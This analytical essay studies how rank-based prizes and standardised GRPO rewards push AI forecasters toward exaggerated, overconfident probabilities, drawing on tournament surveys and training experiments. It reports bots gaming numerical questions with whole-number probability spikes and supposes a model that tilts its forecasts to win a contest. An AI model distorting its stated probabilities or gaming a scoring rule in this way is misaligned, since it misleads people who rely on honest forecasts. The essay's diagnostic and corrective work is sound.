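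Extra variance helps the leaders very little. GreeneiBot2's interval implies that its total had a standard deviation of about 540, so variance made up only about 1% of the total's expected square. Doubling the standard deviation would have earned its developer about 3% more if the expected total stayed the same, but a drop of about 80 points, or 1.5%, in that total would have cancelled the gain.

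The effect on a single forecast is smaller still. Under the log score, the best report y for someone who believes p satisfies

y/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p) × (her expected total if the event happens)/(her expected total if it doesn't).

Suppose a bot's probability for an event is 70%, every rival reports 60%, and the bot expects about 5,000 points from the other questions. Its total will be about 5,016 if the event happens and 4,971 if it doesn't, so its best report is 70.2%. In MiniBench, a bot with the same skill might expect 900 points, and its best report under the same payout rule would be about 71%. This supports Metaculus's description of the system as essentially proper with many independent questions.

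Linked questions weaken that argument. When many of the other questions depend on the same war, the bot's expected total might be 5,500 if the event happens and 4,500 if it doesn't. Its best report would then rise to 74%. Metaculus reduces this effect by giving less weight to questions it considers closely linked.

Average bots have a much stronger reason to gamble than leaders do, because a bot with a negative total wins no prize, the same as a bot with a total of zero. Suppose a bot has an expected total of 0 and a standard deviation of 600, and a bolder version of it has an expected total of −300 and a standard deviation of 900. The bolder version earns about 28% more on average, and the gap would be wider after Metaculus withholds prizes under $50. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* (2026) reports that 37 of 133 bot owners won a prize in spring 2026, so most owners finished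 in the part of the field where this incentive is strongest.

The rule used before squaring was worse. It multiplied the exponential of a forecaster's total score by the fraction of time she had predictions standing. The exponential turns a sum of log scores into a product of probabilities, so each question in effect scaled her prize in proportion to the probability she gave the outcome that occurred. Leaving aside the averaging of scores over time, a forecaster with a small share of the pool would have maximised her expected prize by reporting near-certainty in whichever outcome she thought the crowd underrated.

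### Developers who tune a bot to finish first

Rewarding rank could distort an AI forecaster's predictions in three ways. A developer could deliberately make the bot's forecasts bolder, a team could try many versions and keep only the best, or the model itself could adjust its answers to suit the prize rule.

Some developers extremize their bots' forecasts, meaning they push them toward 0 or 1. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* (2026) compares survey answers with results for bots that answered at least 100 questions in the spring season. Bots whose code extremized forecasts tended to have lower average scores, with a correlation of −0.30. This result is weak because Metaculus tested 33 features, and the correlation was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

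We could infer little about rank even from a firm result of this kind, because the survey measured average scores, not the chance of an exceptional total.

In Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* (2026), one developer describes abandoning both extremizing and hedging halfway through the season because they seemed to do more harm than good. Another added extremizing along with several other features and fell from 20th place to about 63rd. A third tried extremizing and then removed it. None of them gives rank as the reason for trying these adjustments. They seem to have wanted better calibrated forecasts, a sensible aim for a bot that averages several forecasts.

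The evidence on whether caution helps is just as mixed. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in the autumn 2025 survey, winners who capped their bots' most extreme forecasts did better than other winners, with a correlation of 0.48. In the spring survey, the correlation between capping and score was −0.03, but that comparison also included bots that won nothing.

These surveys could easily miss deliberate gaming. Prize winners had to respond and most others didn't, so 62% of the spring respondents had won money, compared with 28% of all owners. A developer who had gambled for a prize would also have little reason to tell the organiser.

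Metaculus caught developers exploiting a different weakness. Some numerical questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, accepted a continuous probability curve even though the answer had to be a whole number. According to Metaculus, some bots inflated their scores by putting all their probability on narrow spikes at the whole numbers. Human forecasters couldn't easily do the same because they had to draw their curves by hand. When Metaculus finds such questions, it now converts them to a format with separate whole-number outcomes.

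Adding these spikes is gaming, but it isn't a response to rank, because the spikes raise a bot's expected score and so would earn more under a linear prize too. They are also arguably honest, since Airbus can only deliver a whole number of aircraft.

Developers may update their bots during the season, which a sealed contest would not allow. Someone who is far behind in March could make the bot bolder for the remaining questions, as some players in MacKay's department seem to have done. No developer describes doing this in the published comments.

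### Keeping the best of many versions

A team can end up with a bot that exaggerates without anyone intending it. Suppose the team tests 20 versions on the same small set of questions. Ten are cautious, and their total scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The other ten are bolder, and their totals are half a point worse on average but have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the totals are independent, a bold version gets the best one 79% of the time. The team keeps that version, believing it is the most accurate.

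Testing on more questions shrinks this effect, but bot developers often have few good test questions. One warns in the published comments that the practice questions are too few and too narrow to show how a bot will perform. Another says that bots score far better on past questions than on live ones because their searches turn up the answers. A third wishes he had run several bots in parallel to tell real improvement from noise. That is a good reason to run several, as long as he doesn't report only the best score.

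Limits on entries deal with part of the problem. Metaculus (2025) disqualifies anyone who enters more than once under its general competition rules. Its bot tournaments are looser and allow each user one prize-eligible bot. Two of the top five bots in spring 2026, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, have names that suggest a common developer, which isn't improper. If a developer has to say in advance which bot is competing for the prize, extra bots don't improve her chances of winning it, but they do give her more chances to get a high place she can advertise.

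A limit on entries also doesn't cover the versions that a team tested privately. Readers can't know how many there were unless the team discloses it, and disclosure is poor even on simpler matters. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers in which some omitted the software built around the model, and none of the eight papers on agents reported the cost of running them.

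The clearest evidence that companies select the best of many private versions comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test several versions there privately and publish only the score they liked. It identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena doesn't score probabilities, so the study can't show that such selection makes forecasts bolder, and no comparable study of a forecasting leaderboard seems to exist.

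Metaculus's own bots give an idea of how much luck can raise the best score among many versions. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt and mostly different models. It scored them against one another, so their average was close to zero. If they had all been equally good, the best one would still have averaged roughly 5 points per question because of the winner's curse. The leader, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, averaged 11.3, so luck is unlikely to explain its whole score. But luck could easily have produced its 2.4-point lead over second place.

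### Models that know the prize rule

A language model could exaggerate its forecasts without any help from its developer if it detected that it was in a contest and acted to win. It could easily find the rules, since many bots search the web and Metaculus publishes its scoring system. There is no published evidence that a model has done this in a forecasting tournament, and nobody appears to have tested whether describing a winner-take-all prize in the prompt changes a model's forecasts.

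Metaculus gives its own bots no such motive in their prompt. It tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, and asks it to consider how the question might resolve each way, put extra weight on the status quo, and finish with a probability. The prompt doesn't mention rivals, prizes or a leaderboard, and it doesn't instruct the model to stand out. The advice about the status quo could make forecasts more or less extreme, depending on the question.

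Prize-seeking would also be hard to detect from a bot's forecasts alone. One developer says in the survey comments that his bot did worse after he switched to a newer model, which turned out to be overconfident. A bot gambling for first place could submit the same forecasts as an overconfident one.

### A leaderboard that pays nothing for rank

There is a good case that organisers of a well-designed leaderboard need not worry about these distortions. Suppose the leaderboard publishes each system's average proper score with an interval, pays no prize, and tests each model with a fixed prompt. A model that has no information about its rivals and gains nothing by beating them has no incentive to exaggerate. ForecastBench and the Metaculus model leaderboard come close to this design, apart from the negligible effect of the Brier Index's square root.

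This argument depends more on rank going unrewarded than on forecasters not knowing their rivals' reports. Lichtendahl and Winkler's forecasters don't see each other's reports and still exaggerate, because they care about finishing ahead.

Intervals also help by making first place less valuable. A reader who sees that ten bots can't be separated statistically has less reason to hire the developer of the top one. But people can quote a rank without its interval, and a company with a new model to sell may care more about being first on a public table than about a share of $50,000. A leaderboard without prizes therefore removes the model's incentive to aim for first place more reliably than it removes the developer's.

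The developer's incentive is weakest where the organiser runs the models. On its model leaderboard, Metaculus chooses the prompt and the search tool, so a company can't submit 20 bots and see which does best. The company still chooses which model to release and how to train it. If the training reward depended on beating other answers, the model might have learned to exaggerate before it reached any leaderboard.

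## Which group-relative training signals keep honest reporting optimal

Developers often improve a language model by reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the better answers more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, compares each answer's score with the scores of the model's other answers to the same question. On a forecasting question, the model's own forecasts therefore compete with each other. Whether honest reporting remains optimal depends on how the method converts scores into a training signal.

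### One round of GRPO on a forecasting question

The trainer chooses an event that has already been resolved but that the model can't know about, such as an election held after its training data ends. One round then has five steps:

1. Sample G answers from the model, each ending in a probability.
2. Score every answer against the same outcome with a proper score, such as the negative of the Brier score, so that higher is better.
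3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward.
4. Divide the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. Adjust the model so that answers above zero become more likely and answers below zero less likely.

Answer i, with reward rᵢ, therefore gets the "advantage"

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies GRPO to the negative Brier score in this way to train agents that search for evidence before they forecast. Groups are usually small. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, sampled four answers per question when they trained a language model, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, sampled 16.

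Training makes a forecast more common if that forecast gets a positive advantage on average. This happens even if the model has no information about the contest and no goal of winning it. The "best report" in this setting is the one that training reinforces most.

Suppose the model answers 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on questions that resolve Yes 70% of the time. The table shows each answer's reward after step 3 and its average advantage after step 4.

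| Answer | Minus the mean, event happens | Minus the mean, event doesn't | Average after step 3 | Average after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1225 | +0.2275 | −0.0175 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | −0.0325 | +0.1175 | +0.0125 | −0.09 |
| 0.7 | +0.0375 | −0.0125 | +0.0225 | +0.28 |
| 0.9 | +0.1175 | −0.3325 | −0.0175 | +0.46 |

If training stopped at step 3, it would reinforce the honest 0.7 most and discourage 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation makes 0.9 the most strongly reinforced answer.

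### Why subtracting the mean is harmless

The group's mean includes the answer's own reward. Separating that reward from the rest gives

rᵢ − mean(r) = ((G − 1)/G) × (rᵢ − the other answers' average reward).

The bracket on the right is Kilgour and Gerchak's relative score, which keeps honest reporting optimal in a contest because the average score of the other answers doesn't depend on answer i. The factor in front is the same for every answer. In a group of four, it makes each training step a quarter smaller, which the trainer can offset with a higher learning rate.

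Bereket and Leskovec derive this for yes-or-no questions. Ye and colleagues prove it for any number of outcomes and any group of at least two answers.

The proof requires each reward to depend only on the answer itself and the outcome. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the reward also depends on the other answers. In one case close to forecasting, a model answers survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from some country, and the aim is for the frequencies of its answers to match the real survey. Each answer's reward is twice the share of people who chose that option, minus the share of the other sampled answers that match it. The second term is meant to keep the model from always giving the most popular answer.

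When the model samples two answers, both get the same penalty for matching each other, so subtracting the mean reward cancels the penalty and leaves only the reward for popularity. In one experiment, the squared gap between the model's answers and the survey rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 after, because the model nearly always gave the same answer. A corrected method reduced the gap to 0.08. An ordinary Brier reward has no penalty for matching, so subtracting the mean is still safe.

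### With two answers, only the winner counts

Suppose the group has two answers with different rewards. Each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the two rewards, which is also the standard deviation. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives the better answer +1 and the worse one −1, however close their rewards were. Gao and colleagues note that standardisation keeps only the sign of the difference in this case.

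That is a two-player winner-take-all contest. On a yes-or-no question, the higher of the two forecasts gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, and its average advantage is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive whenever the true probability p is above one half.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model gives two answers, 0.70 and 0.99. With mean-centring alone, the 0.99 has an average advantage of −0.04, so training discourages it. With standardisation, its average advantage is +0.4, the same as 0.71 would get against 0.70, so training keeps pushing answers up toward 1. For an event with a 51% chance, the average advantage is only 0.02, so answers still move toward 1, but much more slowly.

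Human contestants in Lichtendahl and Winkler's model exaggerate partly because a close rival's forecast is further evidence about the event. Two answers sampled from one model on the same evidence may differ only by chance, so neither adds evidence about the event. In that case, the incentive to exaggerate comes entirely from counting wins instead of margins.

### A target that moves with the forecast

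In a larger group, standardisation keeps some information about margins, and the distortion takes a different form. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and σ₀ the standard deviation if it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec show that an answer y has an average advantage of approximately

p × (r(y,1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r(y,0) − μ₀)/σ₀.

Here r(y,1) and r(y,0) are the answer's rewards in the two cases, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the group's means. The means don't depend on y, so they are harmless. The divisors are not, because they scale the reward differently for each outcome. The best report is the one that would be honest if the odds of the event were

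p/(1 − p) × σ₀/σ₁.

In the example with four answers, σ₁ is 0.088 and σ₀ is 0.210. The ratio σ₀/σ₁, about 2.37, moves the target from 0.70 to 0.85, and the closest of the four answers is 0.9.

Ye and colleagues explain the problem another way. Multiplying every reward by ten when the event happens leaves the standardised advantages unchanged (ignoring ε), even though the best report under the new rewards would be 0.96 instead of 0.70. A proper score makes honest reporting optimal by balancing a forecaster's losses under the two outcomes, and standardisation removes the relative size of those losses.

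The formula becomes simpler once the model's answers cluster around some value m. Under the Brier score, raising an answer slightly, by d, changes its reward by 2(1 − m)d if the event happens and by −2md if it doesn't. So if the answers have a spread of s, σ₁ is about 2(1 − m)s and σ₀ is about 2ms. Their ratio is m/(1 − m), and the target odds are

p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − m).

Choosing another smooth, strictly proper score doesn't help. All such scores change by w(m)(1 − m)d in the first case and −w(m)md in the second, where w is a positive weight that differs from score to score. The weight appears in both spreads, so it cancels in their ratio. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) use such weights to build two of the five scores they compare in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*.

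If the true probability is 0.7 and the model has learned to report about 0.7, the target odds are 7:3 times 7:3, or 49:9, which is a probability of 0.845. The effect is the same as counting the model's own forecast as a second, independent piece of evidence.

| Answers cluster near | Target if p = 0.5 | Target if p = 0.6 | Target if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
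| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.845 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The target matches the true probability in every column only when the answers cluster near 0.5. As the answers move toward the target, the target moves further away. If the answers reached the target each time, forecasts for a 70% event would go from 0.70 to 0.845, 0.927, 0.967 and on toward 1. For an event with an even chance, the target is the same as the current answers, so a model that had come to forecast 0.9 for coin tosses would get almost no correction.

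When the answers are very close together, each one's standardised advantage is the number of standard deviations it lies above the group's average forecast, with the sign reversed if the event doesn't happen. The expected advantage is therefore 2p − 1 times that distance. This matches the two-answer result and holds for a group of any size.

### Assumptions, and cases where the tilt is small

The formula with σ₁ and σ₀ assumes a large group, so that no single answer affects the divisor much. Bereket and Leskovec also ignore the dependence between the group's mean and its standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove the result in the limit of an infinitely large group, for a model whose behaviour and evidence are held fixed. Their agents search for news separately, so the answers in one group can rest on different evidence, and the theorem doesn't exactly describe that training. They also point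 out that the tilted target changes whenever the model does, so standardised training doesn't maximise a single distorted score throughout.

The tilt also depends on how the answers are distributed. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal by symmetry and honest reporting is optimal. Bereket and Leskovec estimated advantages for an event with a 70% chance and found almost no bias when the answers were spread this way. When the answers were concentrated around the truth, standardisation overvalued overconfident ones, and it did so even more when the answers were already overconfident. So if the model starts out guessing widely, the incentive is sound at first but gets worse as the model learns.

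A large ε weakens the tilt because adding the same number to both divisors brings their ratio closer to 1. If the answers cluster around 0.7 with a spread of 0.05, the divisors are 0.03 and 0.07, and an ε of 0.1 lowers the target from 0.845 to about 0.75. But developers choose ε only to avoid dividing by zero, and Ye and colleagues used one millionth when they tested standardisation.

The tilt should mostly disappear if every answer has its own outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to attempt a task and state how confident they are of succeeding. Each attempt in a group succeeds or fails separately, and a Brier reward scores its stated confidence against its own result. A large group contains both successes and failures, so the divisor is about the same whether a given attempt succeeded or not. The tilt would remain on tasks where all the attempts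 tend to succeed or fail together, because those attempts in effect share one outcome, as forecasts of the same event do.

### More than two outcomes

For a question with several possible outcomes, Ye and colleagues show that the target is each outcome's probability divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. The target matches the true probabilities only if all the spreads are equal. If the likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, the target is more extreme than the true probabilities, as in the two-outcome case. Otherwise it can be flatter or shift probability from one outcome to another.

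Dividing rewards by their spread within a group can flatten a forecast. In one example, three candidates have true chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. The model's answers cluster around those figures, varying only in the first candidate's chance and splitting the rest equally between the other two. Under the Brier score, the spread of rewards is one and a half times as large when the first candidate wins as when either of the others does. Dividing by the spread therefore shifts the target to about 31%, 35% and 35%, so training pushes the favourite into last place. If the true chances were 60%, 20% and 20%, the same kind of disagreement would raise the favourite's target to 69%.

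Standardisation pushes forecasts toward the extremes on yes-or-no questions with clustered answers, but it does not always cause overconfidence. It could distort multiple-choice forecasts in ways that a check for overconfidence would miss.

### Other training signals

Several other training signals also depend on comparing answers. Each keeps honest reporting optimal if the comparison doesn't change which report does best on average. The table shows where each signal pushes a model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions with a true probability of 0.7, when every answer's reward is its Brier score or is derived from it.

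| Training signal | Where the forecasts go |
|---|---|
| Score minus the other answers' average | 0.7 |
| Score minus the group's mean | 0.7 |
| Score minus a learned estimate of the score | 0.7 |
| Standardised score, answers clustered | Toward 1 |
| Share of the other answers beaten | Toward 1 |
| Better score of two answers | Scattered, half of them outside 0.44–0.88 |

The signal in the first row is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which differs from mean-centring only by the factor (G − 1)/G. The third row is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction. A poor prediction makes learning noisier but doesn't favour any report, because it is made before the part of the answer it is used to judge. PPO also limits how far each update can move the model, which could in principle introduce bias, but Bereket and Leskovec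 found no sign that it harmed calibration. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained forecasters with ReMax, which subtracts the reward of the answer the model produces when it always picks the most likely next word. This doesn't favour any report either, because the subtracted reward doesn't depend on the answer being judged.

Rewarding an answer's rank within its group fails to keep honest reporting optimal, whatever the group's size. In the example with four answers, the win rate, meaning the share of the other answers that an answer beats, averages 30% for a forecast of 0.5, 43% for 0.6, 57% for 0.7 and 70% for 0.9. Whenever the event is more likely than not, the highest forecast has the highest average win rate. Win rates also add up to the same total in every group, so training can only move reward from one answer to another. Gao and colleagues show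 that when a win rate is added to an ordinary reward, mean-centring amplifies it, by a third in a group of four.

Developers have trained forecasters on rank alone. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had a model make two different forecasts on each of 9,427 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, to favour whichever forecast was closer to the outcome. If the event didn't happen, a 5% forecast beat a 10% forecast by as much as it would have beaten a 90% one. DPO also penalises departures from the model's original behaviour, but only weakly at the setting they chose. For events with a 70% chance, the DPO loss is lowest when training has multiplied the model's odds of giving the higher forecast rather than the lower one by about 4,800.

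Their forecasts nevertheless improved. The average Brier score of one model, Phi-4, fell from 0.221 to 0.200, while a control version trained on random rankings scored 0.214. The share of its forecasts with very good scores, below 0.05, rose from 21% to 36%, and the share with very bad scores, above 0.5, rose from 7.3% to 8.9%. Exaggeration would produce more scores at both ends, but so would learning to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the better average shows that the model did learn something. Four or five passes through the data would not have brought the model near the minimum of the DPO loss, so we can infer little from this result about how far the exaggeration would eventually go.

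### Rewarding the best of several answers

On mathematics and programming problems, developers sometimes care about the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k. The equivalent for graded rewards, max@k, is the best score among k attempts. These measures make sense when somebody can check the attempts and keep the best one. A forecaster's client can't do that, because nobody knows which forecast was best until the outcome is known.

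Rewarding a group of forecasts for its best member encourages the model to scatter them, even under a proper score. Suppose a trainer rewards a pair of forecasts for the better of their two Brier scores, where lower is better, and the event is a coin toss. Two honest forecasts of 0.5 always score 0.25. Two forecasts drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 have an average best score of 0.167, and no other distribution does better. For an event with a 70% chance, honest pairs average 0.21 and the best possible scattering averages 0.145. The median of that scattering is still 0.7, so an organiser could recover the honest forecast by taking the median of many samples, but anyone who asked the model once could get almost any number.

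To optimise max@k, training has to credit each answer with what it adds to the group's best score. In the four-answer example, the forecast of 0.9 gets the credit if the event happens and 0.5 gets it if it doesn't, so the honest forecast of 0.7 never gets any. Gao and colleagues point out that if the trainer instead gives every answer the group's best score as its reward, subtracting the mean leaves zero for all of them and the model learns nothing.

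### The case for standardisation

Standardisation became popular on tasks with fixed answers, where it doesn't have this flaw. Suppose a mathematics answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the model gets a question right with probability s. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that a right answer then has a standardised advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and a wrong one −√(s/(1 − s)). On a question the model gets right 10% of the time, a right answer gets +3 and a wrong one −0.33. Without dividing by the standard deviation, they would get +0.9 and −0.1. The rare success therefore has a much larger effect on the model, which is useful when it most needs to learn from successes.

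Mroueh proves that repeated rounds of GRPO training, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, settle at a higher success rate than the original model's. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO in effect maximises a rescaled version of the chance of a correct answer. The rescaled value rises whenever that chance rises, so the model still does best by being right every time.

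Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, explain why dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can also speed up learning. When a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds on a question, its success rate responds smoothly to small changes in the model, and a larger step is safe. When it succeeds about half the time, the response can curve more sharply, and a smaller step is better. The standard deviation is small in the first case and large in the second, so dividing by it adjusts the step in the right direction. Under their assumptions, which include that learning from one question doesn't disturb the others, they prove that the division gives a better guarantee on the speed of learning as long as the standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, averages less than 0.4.

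Standardisation has a modest measured benefit. Ge and colleagues found that it helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two sets of mathematics problems, mainly in the middle of training, but they found no statistically significant difference between the methods at 7 billion parameters. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared versions of GRPO on a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, the standard version solved 52.6% of the problems. A version without standardisation or the usual adjustment for answer length solved 52.9% in one run and 54.4% in another, so its lead was about as large as the difference between its two runs.

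None of these arguments applies to forecasting, because a mathematics problem has only one correct answer and so only one divisor. Dividing by it changes how much the model learns from that problem compared with others, but not which answer is best. A forecasting question has a different divisor for each possible outcome, and the outcome depends on chance, so dividing can change which forecast is best. Turtel and colleagues therefore keep the mean-centring but drop the division when they train forecasters. They also drop the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, since it would make forecasts less accurate to keep them similar to the old ones.

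A trainer can still get steadier steps by dividing by a number that doesn't depend on the outcome. On a yes-or-no question, the program has every forecast in the group, so it can compute the spread of rewards under each outcome and always divide by the average of the two. In the four-answer example, that average is 0.149. The honest forecast of 0.7 then has an average advantage of 0.15, the highest in the group, and the average advantage of the 0.9 forecast falls back below zero.

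## Training experiments with and without standardised rewards

If dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation turns training into a contest for first place, a model's forecasts should drift toward certainty when it is trained with the division but not without it. Bereket and Leskovec ran this comparison, as did Ye and colleagues. In both studies, standardisation made the forecasts overconfident but hardly changed how often the model picked the right answer.

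### Twenty known probabilities

Bereket and Leskovec began with invented questions, so they knew every true probability. They drew a probability between 0 and 1 for each of 20 categories and generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers were yes at those rates. A table of weights served as the language model, with one weight for each combination of category and possible report from 1% to 99%. The reward was the log score.

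Training with standardised GRPO produced reports of 1% for every category whose true probability was below one half and 99% for every category whose true probability was above it. Forecasters who care only about beating one rival give similarly extreme reports. Training with unstandardised GRPO, the leave-one-out method or PPO produced reports close to the true probabilities.

To measure calibration error, Bereket and Leskovec sorted the forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and averaged the gap between the forecasts in each bin and how often the events happened. The error was 0.239 with standardisation and 0.002 without it. We would expect an error of 0.239 from a model that always reports the most extreme probability allowed. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, those above 50% average 75%, which is 24 percentage points below a forecast of 99%.

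A model that reports only 1% and 99% has an average log score of about −1.16 on such questions, compared with −0.69 for a model that always reports 50%. Standardised training therefore made the model score worse than constant 50% forecasts on the reward it was supposed to maximise.

Bereket and Leskovec got the same result regardless of how aggressively they trained. They tried one update and ten updates for each batch of answers, and both loose and very tight limits on how far an update could move the model. Standardised GRPO had a calibration error of 0.239 every time, and no other method exceeded 0.008.

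### Predicting gene experiments

The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and real data from CRISPR screens, in which biologists lower the activity of one gene at a time and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. The model read the name of the targeted gene and a list of 15 genes that marked a pattern of activity, then estimated the probability that lowering the targeted gene's activity would strongly affect that pattern. Bereket and Leskovec balanced the data so that about half the answers were yes, and tested the model on genes it hadn't seen in training.

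The table compares GRPO with and without standardisation in both experiments. "Ranking" is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Accuracy" is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%.

| Experiment | Measure | With standardisation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known probabilities | Calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 |
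| | Ranking | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| | Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Gene experiments | Calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| | Ranking | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| | Accuracy | 67% | 68% |

Accuracy barely changes because a forecast moved from 60% to 99% stays on the same side of 50%, so a leaderboard that counted correct answers would have ranked the two versions about equally. Mathematics tests wouldn't show the difference either, since *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* found that the choice of normalisation had little effect on the share of problems solved. The ranking of events by probability does get worse, because a model that reports 99% for everything above 50% can't place a 95% event above a 55% one.

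The figure of 0.292 probably overstates the harm to a careful developer's model. Bereket and Leskovec tested all four methods at the same late point in training, when the other three performed best. They deliberately used the late version of the standardised model to see where its training was heading. Its reward on validation questions had started falling much earlier, so a developer watching that reward would have stopped and kept a less overconfident model. But a developer watching only accuracy would have had little reason to stop.

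### A forecaster that searches for news

Ye and colleagues tested standardisation in a setting much closer to how people would use an AI forecaster. Their system, AlphaBet, trains the language model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model is trained to search a news archive, read some of the articles, and give a probability for each possible outcome.

The experiment compared four versions of the model, two trained with the Brier score as the reward and two with the log score. Within each pair, the only difference was that one version divided the rewards by their standard deviation. The evaluation used 3,188 forecasts on 230 later events. The model forecast each event on several dates, four times on each date.

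These questions had about eight possible outcomes on average. The Brier score here adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the actual result across all outcomes, so it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for certainty in a wrong outcome. Lower Brier scores and higher log scores are better.

| Reward used in training | Measure | With standardisation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
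| Brier | Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| | Log score | −2.005 | −1.515 |
| | Invalid forecasts | 121 | 3 |
| Log | Brier score | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| | Log score | −2.127 | −1.542 |
| | Invalid forecasts | 10 | 13 |

Standardisation worsened both scores, whichever one was used as the reward, and the effect grew as training went on. Both standardised versions ended with a worse Brier score than the untrained model's 0.731. The one trained on the log score did slightly worse than giving every outcome the same probability, which scores 0.771. Yet the standardised versions picked the actual outcome about as often as the others, and neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant.

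Part of the gap in Brier scores between the Brier-trained pair comes from 121 forecasts by the standardised version that the scoring program couldn't use, each of which counted as a Brier score of 2. Leaving out each version's invalid forecasts narrows the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. In the log-trained pair, the gap is about 0.09 after the same exclusion. Ye and colleagues tested only forecasts that were valid in both versions, and standardisation still did significantly worse on both scores. Their tests account for chance in the choice of questions but not in the training runs, so it is reassuring that the two pairs agree.

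They split the Brier score into parts to see what had gone wrong. Reliability measures how closely the stated probabilities match the frequencies of events, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Most of the loss in accuracy came from worse reliability, because the standardised models gave the outcomes they rated most likely higher probabilities than the results justified. With more than two outcomes, standardisation could in theory have moved the probabilities closer together, but here it pushed them further apart.

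This is a better result than the one with 20 known probabilities, where standardisation erased most of the differences between forecasts. If AlphaBet's resolution is mostly intact, a developer could probably undo much of the overconfidence after training by checking how often events happen when the model forecasts 90% and adjusting its forecasts to match, but leaving out the division is simpler.

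The log reward also had a small flaw. Ye and colleagues treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% to avoid a score of minus infinity, so a model that believes an outcome has a 0.05% chance can score better by reporting zero and moving the 0.05% to other outcomes. Both log-trained versions had this flaw, so it can't explain the gap between them.

### What remains once standardisation is gone

A strictly proper reward and mean-centred training make honest reporting optimal, but a model may not reach that optimum during training. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with five strictly proper scores and no standardisation. The model read summaries of news articles and then forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions. Every run used the same settings and the same 7,076 training questions, and lasted 200 steps.

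Two of the scores, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), come from a family that lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors are penalised most. Beta(2,8) puts most of the weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most of it near 50%. The table shows the results on 965 test questions, with five forecasts for each question.

| Score used as the reward | Calibration error | Brier score |
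|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.043 | 0.1653 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.1677 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.1680 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.1648 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.1731 |
| No training | 0.110 | 0.1861 |

Training with each of the five rewards improved the model, but the worst reward left more than twice the calibration error of the best. Using a proper reward without standardisation therefore doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated model.

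The table shows only one training run for each score, and much of the variation between its rows could be luck. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 for the log score and from 0.059 to 0.073 for the Brier score. The first four rows of the table differ by less than the three log runs did.

Averaging over several runs can even change which reward ranks best. In the single-run table, the Brier-trained model has the best Brier score, but over three runs the log-trained models did slightly better on average by both the Brier score and the log score. A choice of reward based on the single-run table would therefore depend partly on luck, as would a ranking of forecasters based on one short contest.

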